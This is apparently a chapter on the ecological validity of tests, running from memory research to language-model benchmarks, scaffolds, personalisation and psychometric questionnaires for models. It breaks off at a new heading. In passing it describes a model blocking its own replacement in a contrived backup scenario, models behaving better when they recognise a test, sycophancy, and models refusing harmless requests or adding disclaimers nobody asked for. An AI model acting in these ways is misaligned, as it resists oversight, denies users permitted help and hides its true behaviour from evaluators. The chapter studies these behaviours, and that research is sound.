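The modern sense of the term spread in the 1970s. In a well-known 1978 conference address, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that memory researchers worked in artificial settings with materials such as lists of unrelated words. He thought their research lacked ecological validity, meaning that its findings were unlikely to hold in everyday life. Kvavilashvili and Ellis point out in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* that he never wanted to abolish laboratory experiments, and that by 1988 he had softened his judgement and was praising the field's renewed vigour.

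The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner offered a stricter definition in the same decade, under which a study was ecologically valid to the extent that its subjects experienced the environment the investigator assumed they were experiencing. By this standard, a laboratory is a good place to study how children react to unfamiliar surroundings but a poor place to study how they behave at home, because the unfamiliarity makes young children more anxious and less socially competent. Scripted safety scenarios can fail the same standard, since a model that recognises the scenario as a test isn't in the situation the researcher had in mind.

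Hammond thought that this change of meaning had corrupted both of Brunswik's concepts. The newer meaning also appears in research on language models. Malaviya (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, cites Brunswik for the idea that experimental results should generalise to real-world contexts. Few readers will be confused by this usage, but anyone who says that test conditions should represent real use is asking for Brunswik's representative design, and so has to answer his question of how the situations were sampled.

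A more serious complaint is that researchers rarely explain what they mean by "real". *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) introduces this complaint with a dispute between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills. At the end of the nineteenth century, Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Mills objected that a cat in a small box can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what about them was unsuitable.

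The same reply applies to critics who dismiss benchmarks as "sterile." Their complaint becomes useful once they name a condition the test leaves out, such as earlier conversation, and say how including it would change the score.

Holleman and colleagues also doubt that researchers can rank experiments from simple to complex. Vision scientists use a blurred striped patch because they can describe it with a short formula, but someone lying in a scanner sees an odd, zebra-like circle. People can misjudge prompts in the same way. A multiple-choice question seems artificial to a person who wants advice, but language models have been trained on many of them.

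There is also no single "real world" for a test to resemble. In one study that Holleman and colleagues discuss, pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers compared this with other natural settings and concluded that they couldn't generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues prefer to speak of cake-baking attention, waiting-room attention and garage-sale attention. "Real use" of a chatbot also varies, from a student checking an essay to a programmer fixing a server or a widower who wants someone to talk to. A test could represent one of these uses well and the others badly.

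Specifying the context is sound advice, but it isn't enough, because if every context needed its own study, no test could predict anything new. Forecasters also need some idea of which differences matter. Hammond gives a usable criterion, which is to sample the variables that would produce a critically different result if the researcher ignored them.

### Verisimilitude and veridicality

Neuropsychologists need to know whether a patient with a brain injury can live alone or return to work, and they distinguish two parts of ecological validity that others treat as one. Franzen and Wilhelm proposed the distinction in 1996. Verisimilitude is how closely a test resembles the tasks of daily life, and veridicality is how well it predicts the way the patient manages them. Veridicality is criterion validity with an everyday outcome, and researchers can measure it. Verisimilitude rests on judgement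 and has no empirical indicator, according to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for schizophrenia.

Even with both words available, researchers used "ecological validity" to mean different things. Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research*, reviewed 90 studies of lifelike tests of planning and self-control. Only 28 defined the term. Of those, 14 required both resemblance and prediction, 10 prediction alone and 4 resemblance alone. Across all 90, about a third used the term for prediction and another third for prediction together with resemblance. In the rest, the meaning was unclear or something else, such as agreement with other tests. One influential article from 1998 called tests modelled on everyday activities "inherently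 ecologically valid", and some later authors took this to mean that such tests didn't need checking against patients' lives.

The reviewers' most telling example is a 2009 study of a test in which children cook. The study defined ecological validity partly as the ability to predict daily functioning. It found no association between the test and two measures of daily functioning, but still called the test ecologically valid. With only ten brain-injured children, the study could easily have missed a real association, but it didn't show one. Suchy and colleagues want researchers to define "ecological validity" every time they use it or replace it with a more concrete term, such as criterion validity.

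This caution applies to language model research, where new tests are increasingly promoted as "realistic". Readers who see a benchmark described as "ecologically valid" should check whether anyone compared its scores with what happened to users.

### Why a realistic test may not predict

The argument that a test predicts real behaviour because it is realistic depends on at least five assumptions, and researchers have found problems with each.

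1. The test resembles the particular use that the forecast is about. A real kitchen and a real cake make for a natural setting, but they are little help in predicting how often strangers in a waiting room look at each other.
2. The features that the test copies are the ones that affect the outcome. The children's cooking test copied a household task closely, and its authors still found no link with daily functioning.
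3. The one who takes the test treats the situation as real. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article on aggression experiments, concludes that results generalise according to the meaning that subjects give the setting, whatever its surface realism. A laboratory can have the same toys as a child's bedroom and still make the child anxious.
4. Cases occur in the test about as often as they do in life. The matchmaking study in the previous section used real sales conversations, but its sample had a far higher share of buyers than the platform does, which inflated the correlation between quality and purchase.
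5. The measurement is sound. Kvavilashvili and Ellis discuss studies in which people had to remember to post a card or make a phone call on a set date. This is what remembering is like in ordinary life, but the researchers couldn't control who used a written reminder, or tell who had forgotten from who couldn't be bothered.

If these five assumptions hold, a realistic test should predict quite well how a model behaves with real users. Making a test more realistic mostly helps with the first two assumptions and can make the last less likely to hold, because researchers have less control in a natural setting.

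Realism isn't necessary for prediction either. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he needed fewer repetitions to relearn a list of nonsense syllables, even after he had completely forgotten it. A century later, other researchers found the same effect with the forgotten names of celebrities. In 1897 Adolf Jost compared 24 repetitions of a list spread over twelve days with 24 repetitions over three days, and recall was three times better with the longer schedule. Later studies found that spaced practice also worked better for learning spelling lists and multiplication facts in classrooms, and for postal workers learning to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that the old experiments were no less ecologically valid than the more lifelike ones that followed, because their findings held outside the laboratory.

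These examples don't justify every artificial test. Kvavilashvili and Ellis admit that there are few of them, partly because memory researchers seldom tried to repeat their laboratory findings in ordinary settings. In each case, nobody knew that the result would carry over until someone ran the later study. The direction of the effect carried over, but not necessarily its size. Jost remembered three times as many syllables, but that is no reason to expect a postal worker to remember three times as many postcodes.

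*The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests*, a review of research on everyday cognitive skills, similarly finds that many tests of brain function predict everyday functioning moderately well. They predict best when the outcome involves the same mental ability as the test, so a memory test best predicts memory problems. For language models, this is a reason to care more about whether the test and the outcome require the same skill than about whether the prompt contains typing errors.

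### When an artificial test is enough

In a 1983 article in the *American Psychologist*, Mook defended artificial experiments on the ground that researchers may not want to predict everyday behaviour at all. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can occur, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, the artificiality may strengthen their case.

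Much safety testing fits this defence. Suppose a developer claims that its model would never block its own replacement, and the model blocks it in 4 of 100 runs of the backup scenario. Those runs disprove the claim even if the scenario is contrived. An artificial scenario can also strengthen a reassuring result. If a model leaves the setting alone even when the memo is cruel, the deadline is tomorrow and nobody is watching, it will probably leave it alone in an ordinary office, unless it behaved well because it recognised a test.

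Mook's defence doesn't apply to rates. Those 4 runs in 100 don't mean that 4% of companies with such a backup system will have trouble, because the researcher wrote the scenario to provoke the behaviour. Anyone who quotes the 4% as a forecast is making a different claim from the one Mook defended and needs evidence that the scenario represents real offices.

### Memory and personalisation

A practical way to forecast real use from a test is to look for conditions the test leaves out and check whether adding them changes the result. To help find these conditions, Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, borrow a scheme from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler. It compares a test with its target in three respects: the setting, the material people encounter, and the response the researcher measures. Liao and Xiao accept that realism takes time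 and money, so they expect researchers to keep using cheap approximations while being open about their limits.

Benchmarks usually put each question to a model that has no record of earlier exchanges, but chatbot products may store facts about the user or draw on past searches. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested whether this difference matters by having real users put the same questions to their own accounts.

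The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in, pasted 13 prepared prompts into the chatbot and copied the replies into a survey. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash (both now old), through the developer interface (API) with no user history.

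Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. On all nine, and on all three measures of variety, the replies from users' accounts were more varied than the replies without history. When asked about companies, the model recommended Tesla 93% of the time without history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. A forecast based on the replies without history would have put the rate of Tesla recommendations in users' accounts at more than two and a half times its actual level.

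The other four prompts came from benchmarks. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and two were moral judgements from ETHICS. On one medical question, each of the four possible answers was given to at least one user, including some answers that never appeared without a history. The moral questions were less informative because they had only two possible answers.

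The study is good evidence that the same prompt can lead to different replies in the product, but weaker evidence about the cause and size of the effect. The researchers chose the four benchmark questions because the models' answers to them already varied without any history. This sensibly avoided questions with obvious answers, but it means the results can't show how often personalisation changes the answer to an ordinary benchmark question.

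The participants also pasted prompts that someone else had written. Keeping the wording constant helps with the comparison, but it removes one of the main ways users differ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their field test still falls short of authentic use.

The largest uncertainty is what caused the difference. Besides memory, a product can differ from the programmers' interface in the company's hidden instructions, access to web search and the settings that control randomness. The field test changed all of these at once. To isolate the effect of the user's history, the researchers ran simulations through the programmers' interface, adding either an invented user profile or conversations from a public collection of chat logs. The profiles usually increased variety the most, even beyond the level seen in real accounts. So information about the user can cause a change this large, but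 the study doesn't establish that it caused the fall from 93% to 35%. An invented profile may also affect a model more strongly than a product's memory does.

Greater variety in answers is sometimes appropriate. A nurse and a welder who ask which companies to look into should get different answers. The wide spread of answers to a medical question with one correct answer is more worrying.

To compare whole benchmark scores, Wang and colleagues put 514 MMLU questions to each model ten times without history, and then with ten simulated users for each method. Scores varied more between the simulated users than between the runs without history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without history. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public ranking, so the researchers conclude that personalisation could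 completely reorder such rankings.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Personalisation changes the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others', and two models are too few to show how common that is. Averaging over many users also shrinks the differences between individuals. The result does support the narrower claim that the best model on average may not be the best one for a particular user.

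The researchers also counted questions for which a simulated user with a chat history got an answer that hadn't appeared in any of the ten plain runs. This happened for 23% of questions with GPT-4o mini and 25% with Gemini. Some of these new answers are due to chance, because ten more plain runs would also have produced a few.

### Surrounding software and answer format

Companies also run models inside software called scaffolds, which split up tasks, call tools or have several copies of a model check one another. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much scaffolds change the results of safety tests. He registered his plan in advance, then tested six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through each of three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers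 in total.

Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and action, and the other scaffold uses several agents. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. The third scaffold, map-reduce, divides a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

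Gringras traced much of this drop to missing answer options. The benchmark questions were multiple choice, but the step that divided them up usually lost the options. In a check of 150 questions, the options were present in 75 of the inputs to that step, but each copy of the model received them at most five times. The copies therefore usually answered an open question, and the final step had to match their answers to the options.

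He then compared the two formats on identical questions. Without answer options, the share of safe answers rose by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 points on the sycophancy test, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 9.2 points. Another scaffold, which gave the whole question to three copies of the model, had almost no effect within either format. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without the scaffold. With open questions, 837 were safe or correct with it and 843 without it.

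So in this experiment, the question format mattered more than the software. Users seldom offer a chatbot four lettered options, so the open format is closer to most real use, and multiple-choice tests may make models look more sycophantic than they are. But some of the 19.6 points could come from a lenient judge, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open ones. The scoring method had large effects elsewhere in the study. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords, four of five exploratory findings would have been different, and some of those would have reversed.

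The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised it for Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Those changes differ by 35.6 points, nearly the full range of the six models' scores when they answered directly, which ran from 11% to 49%. A company that picked a model by its direct score and then used it in this scaffold could easily have picked the wrong one.

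A scaffold can have a large effect on the model someone is about to deploy, even though the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in the paper's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. When one model gets worse and another gets better, the changes largely cancel out in the average.

Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. By the square-root rule from the first section, a reliability of 0.25 limits the score's correlation with any outcome to at most 0.5. Given the interval, that limit could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.94.

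These results do not measure what happens to users. Every item was still a test question, and a company that uses map-reduce to summarise contracts will probably never give its system a multiple-choice question about social bias. The 7.3 points are therefore a poor predictor of harm in deployed products, but better evidence that a score for the bare model may no longer apply once software has changed the model's input. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of the experiment, and he asks for an independent team to repeat it with a different model.

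### Longer conversations and the user's circumstances

Single-message tests also leave out the rest of the conversation. Even if a model behaves the same way at every turn, a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. In the invented sycophancy test, the model went along with 3% of falsehoods. If a user states ten falsehoods in one conversation and the model's replies are independent, the chance that it goes along with at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A regulator who used the 3% figure to estimate the share of conversations that go wrong could underestimate it by a factor of nearly nine.

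Replies in a conversation aren't independent, however. The model reads the earlier messages before writing each reply, so a falsehood it accepts in one reply can influence the next. Failures may therefore cluster in fewer conversations than the calculation suggests, and those conversations may go wrong more badly. A single-message test can't show whether this happens.

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, MMLU scores varied more when each question followed a randomly chosen conversation of more than four turns than they did in plain repetitions. Even text that nobody chose for its relevance can evidently affect a later answer. But this setup is very different from forty messages about a quarrel with a sister, in which the user gradually persuades the model that she is in the right. The experiment doesn't show how a conversation changes as it grows.

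Tests also tend to leave out who is asking. Gringras cites the IatroBench benchmark, which presents the same clinical case either as a patient's question or as a doctor's consultation. All five models that could be compared gave less information to the patient. A developer who wrote medical test questions in a doctor's voice would therefore overestimate how much patients learn from the model. Getting less information may or may not leave patients worse off, since a detail that helps one patient may endanger another.

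The same problem affects graders. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the model gives the usual maximum of four grams. A grader who sees only this exchange will probably mark the answer as safe. If the grader also knew that the user weighs 42 kilos and drinks heavily, the same answer would look dangerous. Blaming the model may still be unfair, since it didn't know these things either, although it could have asked.

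A safety score can measure whether a reply was reasonable given the prompt, or whether it was safe for the person who received it. Developers have good reason to measure reasonableness, because it shows them what to fix. But predicting harm requires measuring whether replies are safe for the people who receive them, so graders need to know something about those people.

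## Whether questionnaires and bias tests predict what models write

Questionnaires resemble real use less than any other kind of structured test. For example, a model may have to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly it agrees that women are too easily offended, a question users are unlikely to ask. An artificial test can still predict well, though, as the old memory experiments showed. Researchers like questionnaires because they are short, standardised and grounded in psychological theory, and some hope they can replace larger benchmarks. They can do so only if a model's answers help predict what it writes when someone asks for a reference letter or for advice about a difficult boss.

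### Why the answers might not carry over

In people, questionnaire scores do predict behavior, at least somewhat. For example, people who score high on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory tend to judge female job applicants more harshly and recommend them less often for management, probably because the same attitude influences both their answers and their decisions. A manager who thinks women exaggerate their problems at work still holds that opinion when reviewing applications a week after the questionnaire.

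A language model may produce questionnaire answers and reference letters in quite different ways. Developers train models to avoid offensive opinions, and "Women are too easily offended" is a more obvious target for that training than a request for a reference letter. A model could therefore firmly reject the statement and still call female candidates warm and male ones brilliant in its letters. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, suggest this as one reason why the questionnaires they tested predicted so little.

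Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites research by Salecha and colleagues on questionnaires about the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality psychologists use. As models answered more items, their answers shifted by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end, apparently because the additional items made it clearer that they were being tested. The shift was larger in more capable models.

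Contreras puts refusals on standard human scales at close to 30% across major models, so researchers add instructions requiring a number. The scores then include answers that the models would not have given a user. Röttger and colleagues raised this problem for political questionnaires in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that a model's survey answers often differ from what it writes when it can reply freely.

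Rating scales add their own errors. Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* that models' answers deviate systematically from typical human ones. Contreras reports that the tendency to agree with opposite statements shifted the answers of the three models they tested by up to 1.5 points.

Psychologists check a questionnaire on a sample of people, but it's unclear what a sample of models would be. Factor analysis, which looks for the few traits behind many answers, needs individuals who differ from one another. A researcher can count each model as one individual, but many models are closely related. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, a very large sample for this field. The alternative is to have one model play many characters and count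 each character as an individual, but the results may then depend on which characters the researcher invented.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues treated each of 17 models as an individual. They gave each model three well-established questionnaires and paired each questionnaire with a task that should reveal the same attitude.

The questionnaire for sexism was the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. Each model also wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. A program counted words that fit gender stereotypes found in research on human-written letters, such as "brilliant" for men and "caring" for women. A score above 1 means the model used these words in the stereotyped way.

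The racism questionnaire asks, for instance, whether Black Americans would be as well off as white Americans if they only tried harder. In the matching task, the model picks five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 for a user who gives their race and is moving to a large American city. The researchers compared the neighbourhoods on an index of seven census measures, including income and unemployment. A positive score means white users got better neighbourhoods.

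The moral questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. For the task, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who isn't doing their share of the work. GPT-4o labeled whether the advice upheld the relevant value, and its label matched a human label in 88 of 100 checked cases.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Across models, sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection), and fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. Psychologists would usually take this pattern as evidence that the questionnaires are valid, but with only 17 models, the confidence interval for even the largest correlation reaches zero.

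The questionnaire scores did not predict how the models behaved on the tasks. For sexism and racism, Jung and colleagues report weak to strong negative correlations. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. (They dropped one model that couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model, including one that praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit".

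They call this low ecological validity. In the terms used earlier, it is low criterion validity, with a writing task as the criterion. A strong negative correlation can still be used for prediction, however. If it held up in new models, a buyer could prefer the ones that scored worse on the questionnaire, but 16 models are too few to justify doing this.

The letter scores have a flaw that could hide a real relation. The published list of "communal" words, the ones stereotypically used of women, contains "him" and "her" but not "his", so "her work impressed me" counts as communal but "his work impressed me" doesn't. This raises every model's sexism score and may partly explain why all 16 were above 1. It could also distort the ranking if some models use more pronouns than others. Chance variation matters less, since it accounts for only about a sixth of the differences between models' letter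 scores, judging by the published spread over five runs.

Differences in model size may also explain the racism result. A model that knows little about San Antonio can't steer anyone towards its better districts, so it may treat Black and white users alike out of ignorance. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, had a gap of 0.01. Among four Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap grew with size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. Jung and colleagues note that larger models in a family tended to do worse on the housing task while scoring better on the questionnaire. Size alone could therefore produce a negative correlation, even if questionnaire scores were unrelated to behaviour among models of equal size. Comparing models of similar size would help to settle this. Under either explanation, the questionnaire would mislead anyone choosing a model, because the large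 models that people prefer to use would get the most reassuring scores and give the most unequal advice.

Some of the scores barely reflected the content of the questionnaires. Most models kept their answers after a light rewording about as often as 144 people did, but many changed them when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Qwen 2.5 7B then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B kept every answer when only the punctuation changed and none when the order was reversed, as it would if it chose by position and ignored the meaning. Such a score could not correlate sensibly with any behaviour. But unstable answers can't be the whole explanation, since several larger models kept 80% or more of their answers on the sexism questionnaire and the questionnaires still failed to predict behaviour across the group.

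The questionnaires may still have been poorly matched to the tasks. Jung and colleagues used only one kind of task for each attitude, and they suggest that racism might show more clearly elsewhere, for example in the stereotypes a model uses in creative writing.

### Personality questionnaires

The most favourable evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, in which Serapio-García and colleagues gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models, administering items more than half a million times in total. According to Contreras's summary, scores from the largest instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with established human benchmarks for the same traits. When a prompt told a model to take on a personality, the text it wrote shifted in the expected direction. By Jung and colleagues' count, 8 of the 18 models showed high reliability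 and validity.

This is good evidence that a questionnaire can check whether an instruction has taken effect. Someone who tells a chatbot to be outgoing can expect its questionnaire score to rise along with the number of cheerful sentences it writes. The evidence is weaker that a questionnaire can predict what a model writes without such an instruction. The personality prompt comes before both the questionnaire and the writing, so it could make the two agree even if the model's ordinary answers did not predict its ordinary writing. Serapio-García and colleagues also created their sample of individuals from persona descriptions, and Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on the personas chosen.

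Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, which asks about self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models gave more consistent answers than their versions without instruction tuning, and their traits correlated much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-control. A psychologist who saw only the questionnaires might have concluded that the models had developed personalities.

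The researchers then used four tasks, most of them from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones cost points, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.
- In a word-association test, the model pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- In a test of honesty, it answers factual questions, some about things that don't exist, and states its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy and another compares the two statements of confidence.
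- In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. The score is how often it switches.

Psychologists know roughly how these traits relate to such behaviour in people. For example, people with more self-control tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

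Chance alone would make about 5% of the associations significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the answers and the behaviour may be related to some extent. But the direction of the associations varied between traits, tasks and models, so a forecaster who knew only that a model had a high score for self-control couldn't predict which way its behaviour would go. A questionnaire whose associations ran against the human pattern could still be useful if they did so consistently.

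Associations were in the human direction more often for larger models. The share was 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Each percentage is based on at most 30 pairs of trait and task, and only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance. One such result among 12 models could be luck, but together with the results for the other large models, it suggests that the link may grow stronger with scale. All of these models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

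The two studies also differ in their unit of analysis. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, over repeated runs with different system prompts and temperatures, so their percentages for single models indicate whether a model behaves differently under the settings in which it describes itself differently. Jung and colleagues asked whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower ones, which is what someone choosing between models needs to know.

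Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour by changing their personalities. They used three kinds of prompt to make a model agreeable, then tested how well its answers predicted whether it had received the prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness was associated with a roughly 37- to 81-fold increase in the odds that the model had received the prompt, depending on the kind of prompt. For an equal rise in sycophancy, the odds changed by a factor of 0.95 to 1.4. At least one of these small effects was statistically significant, so the persona may have influenced sycophancy, but far less than it influenced the questionnaire answers. A persona with high self-control likewise changed how the models described themselves but had no detectable effect on how many cards they turned over.

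This seems to contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who found that personality prompts did change what models wrote. The results may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. An instruction to be agreeable is largely about tone, which can show in both questionnaire answers and free writing. Giving up an opinion on a moral dilemma is a decision, and a model can keep its opinion while writing in a very friendly tone.

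### A questionnaire written for models

The problem may be that the questionnaires were designed for humans. Extraversion, for example, may not describe any way in which models differ, in which case no test of it could predict what they do. To avoid this problem, Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

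The answers fell into five groups, which he treats as traits. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, and deference means staying within its scope and withholding judgement. A guarded model refuses ambiguous requests, a bold one offers original and confident opinions, and a verbose one adds preambles and offers of further help. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, since the items within each group agreed closely and the same five groups appeared when he analysed the two halves of the data separately.

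To see what the models actually did, Contreras wrote 20 prompts that invited these behaviours without requiring them, and collected 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated the replies, but none rated those from its own company's models. Human raters, 151 in total, rated a sample of 300 replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and human raters | Questionnaire and AI judges | Human raters and AI judges |
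|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human raters and the AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, so their ratings were consistent enough to test the questionnaire against. The questionnaire mostly failed to predict that behavior. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

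The questionnaire's most telling failure was on guardedness. Human ratings of this trait had a reliability of 0.62, the highest of the five, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of nearly 0.8 with them. The actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's answers about itself put it far below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. The answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick put it a little below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

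Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for measurement error. But the interval around the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The questionnaire score was almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (0.12), so counting the words in a few of a chatbot's answers would be a better way to predict whether it will write long ones. The score was somewhat better at predicting offers of further help (0.35).

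For responsiveness, the questionnaire's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human raters'. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges might have accepted it as valid. The gap persisted after Contreras controlled for differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm. Noise in the human ratings doesn't seem to fully explain it either, because correcting for that noise raises the human correlation only to 0.26.

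One possible cause is that the judges and the tested models have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant sounds like. But the evidence for a real difference is thin. The test comparing the two correlations gave *p* = 0.042, without correcting for the choice among five traits, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. The pattern is still a good reason to include human raters when validating a questionnaire, because agreement among AI judges can't reveal an error they all share.

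The judges were more clearly wrong about verbosity. Their ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges more or less equated verbosity with length, whereas the human raters seem to have also considered something else, such as whether the extra words were useful.

Contreras attributes the gap between models' answers and their behaviour to the models' self-descriptions rather than to human vocabulary. His case on vocabulary is strong, but he kept the rating scale, which may be the cause. Some of his 300 items described a situation and offered four possible reactions. The models' rankings on these items were almost unrelated to their rankings on the rating-scale items about the same behaviour (the average correlation was −0.07). If two question formats disagree this badly, at least one would have failed to predict behaviour, whatever the models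 did. A questionnaire in another format might do better, though researchers would first have to show that the four-option items predict anything.

The results also weaken the hope, raised by the larger models in Han and colleagues, that answers become more informative as models get larger. The 25 models included several of the strongest available in early 2026, but their answers were hardly informative. This doesn't rule out an effect of scale, because the two studies measured different traits and analysed them differently.

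### Bias tests

Tests of social bias had the same problem earlier. Researchers divide them into intrinsic measures, which examine a model's internal representations, and extrinsic measures, which examine its behaviour in an application. An intrinsic measure might check whether the numbers that represent "nurse" inside the model are closer to those for "she" than to those for "he". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in 2021 that intrinsic measures did not correlate with bias in applications. The two can differ because a hate speech filter, for example, may never use the association between nurses and women, and it can pick up other biases from the examples it was trained on.

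Tests that measure behaviour may still fail to predict what models write, because many bias benchmarks consist of short puzzles with no context. An invented example is "The surgeon thanked the nurse because she had stayed late. Who stayed late?" A model can learn to reply that the answer is unclear. But when a user asks for a short scene set in a hospital, the model has to choose names and pronouns for the surgeon and the nurse. There is little evidence on how well the puzzles predict bias in that kind of writing, and no good reason to assume that they do.

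Asking a model directly about its prejudices has the same weakness as a sexism questionnaire. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass explicit tests of bias and still show implicit bias, much as people who believe in equality may have prejudices they wouldn't admit to. The paper's word-association test catches biases that a model has learned not to state better than direct questions do. It needs only prompts, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose internal workings are secret.

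Bai and colleagues add that implicit biases matter mainly if they affect the decisions a system makes. A word-association score therefore needs validating too. Yet Han and colleagues used a word-association test as one of their measures of behaviour. If the personality questionnaires had predicted its results, they would only have predicted another structured test.

### How close the tasks come to real use

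The same is true of nearly every outcome in these studies. Researchers wrote most of the prompts for the tasks that Jung and colleagues call "real-world", and no user was waiting for the reply. A lecturer who wants a reference letter usually pastes in the student's grades, mentions a project and then edits the draft. The prompt in the study gives only a name, an age, a gender and an occupation, so the model has to make up everything else. Stereotypes probably affect such a letter more than they would affect one full of facts about a particular student. The housing task is also unrealistic, because few people begin a request for advice on neighbourhoods by stating their race.

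The material closest to users' own is a set of 104 dilemmas about authority and purity, drawn from Reddit posts. But the researchers picked posts that resembled the questionnaire items and had GPT-4o rewrite them, and the original posters were asking other people rather than a model.

These studies test only whether scores predict responses to other prompts, an early step in linking a score to effects on people. They don't cover real use. Failure at this step still counts heavily against the questionnaires. If a sexism score can't identify the models that write stereotyped letters in the laboratory, a personnel department has no reason to rely on it. Even if the score could, the department would still need to check it against its own letters.

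Questionnaires save little money compared with testing behaviour, although their lower cost is the usual argument for them. Jung and colleagues paid $59.28 for everything they generated with two commercial Gemini models, including all the letters, housing recommendations and moral advice. At that price, the personnel department can skip the questionnaire and read what the model writes in response to a few hundred real requests from its staff.

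## User votes and ratings as the outcome

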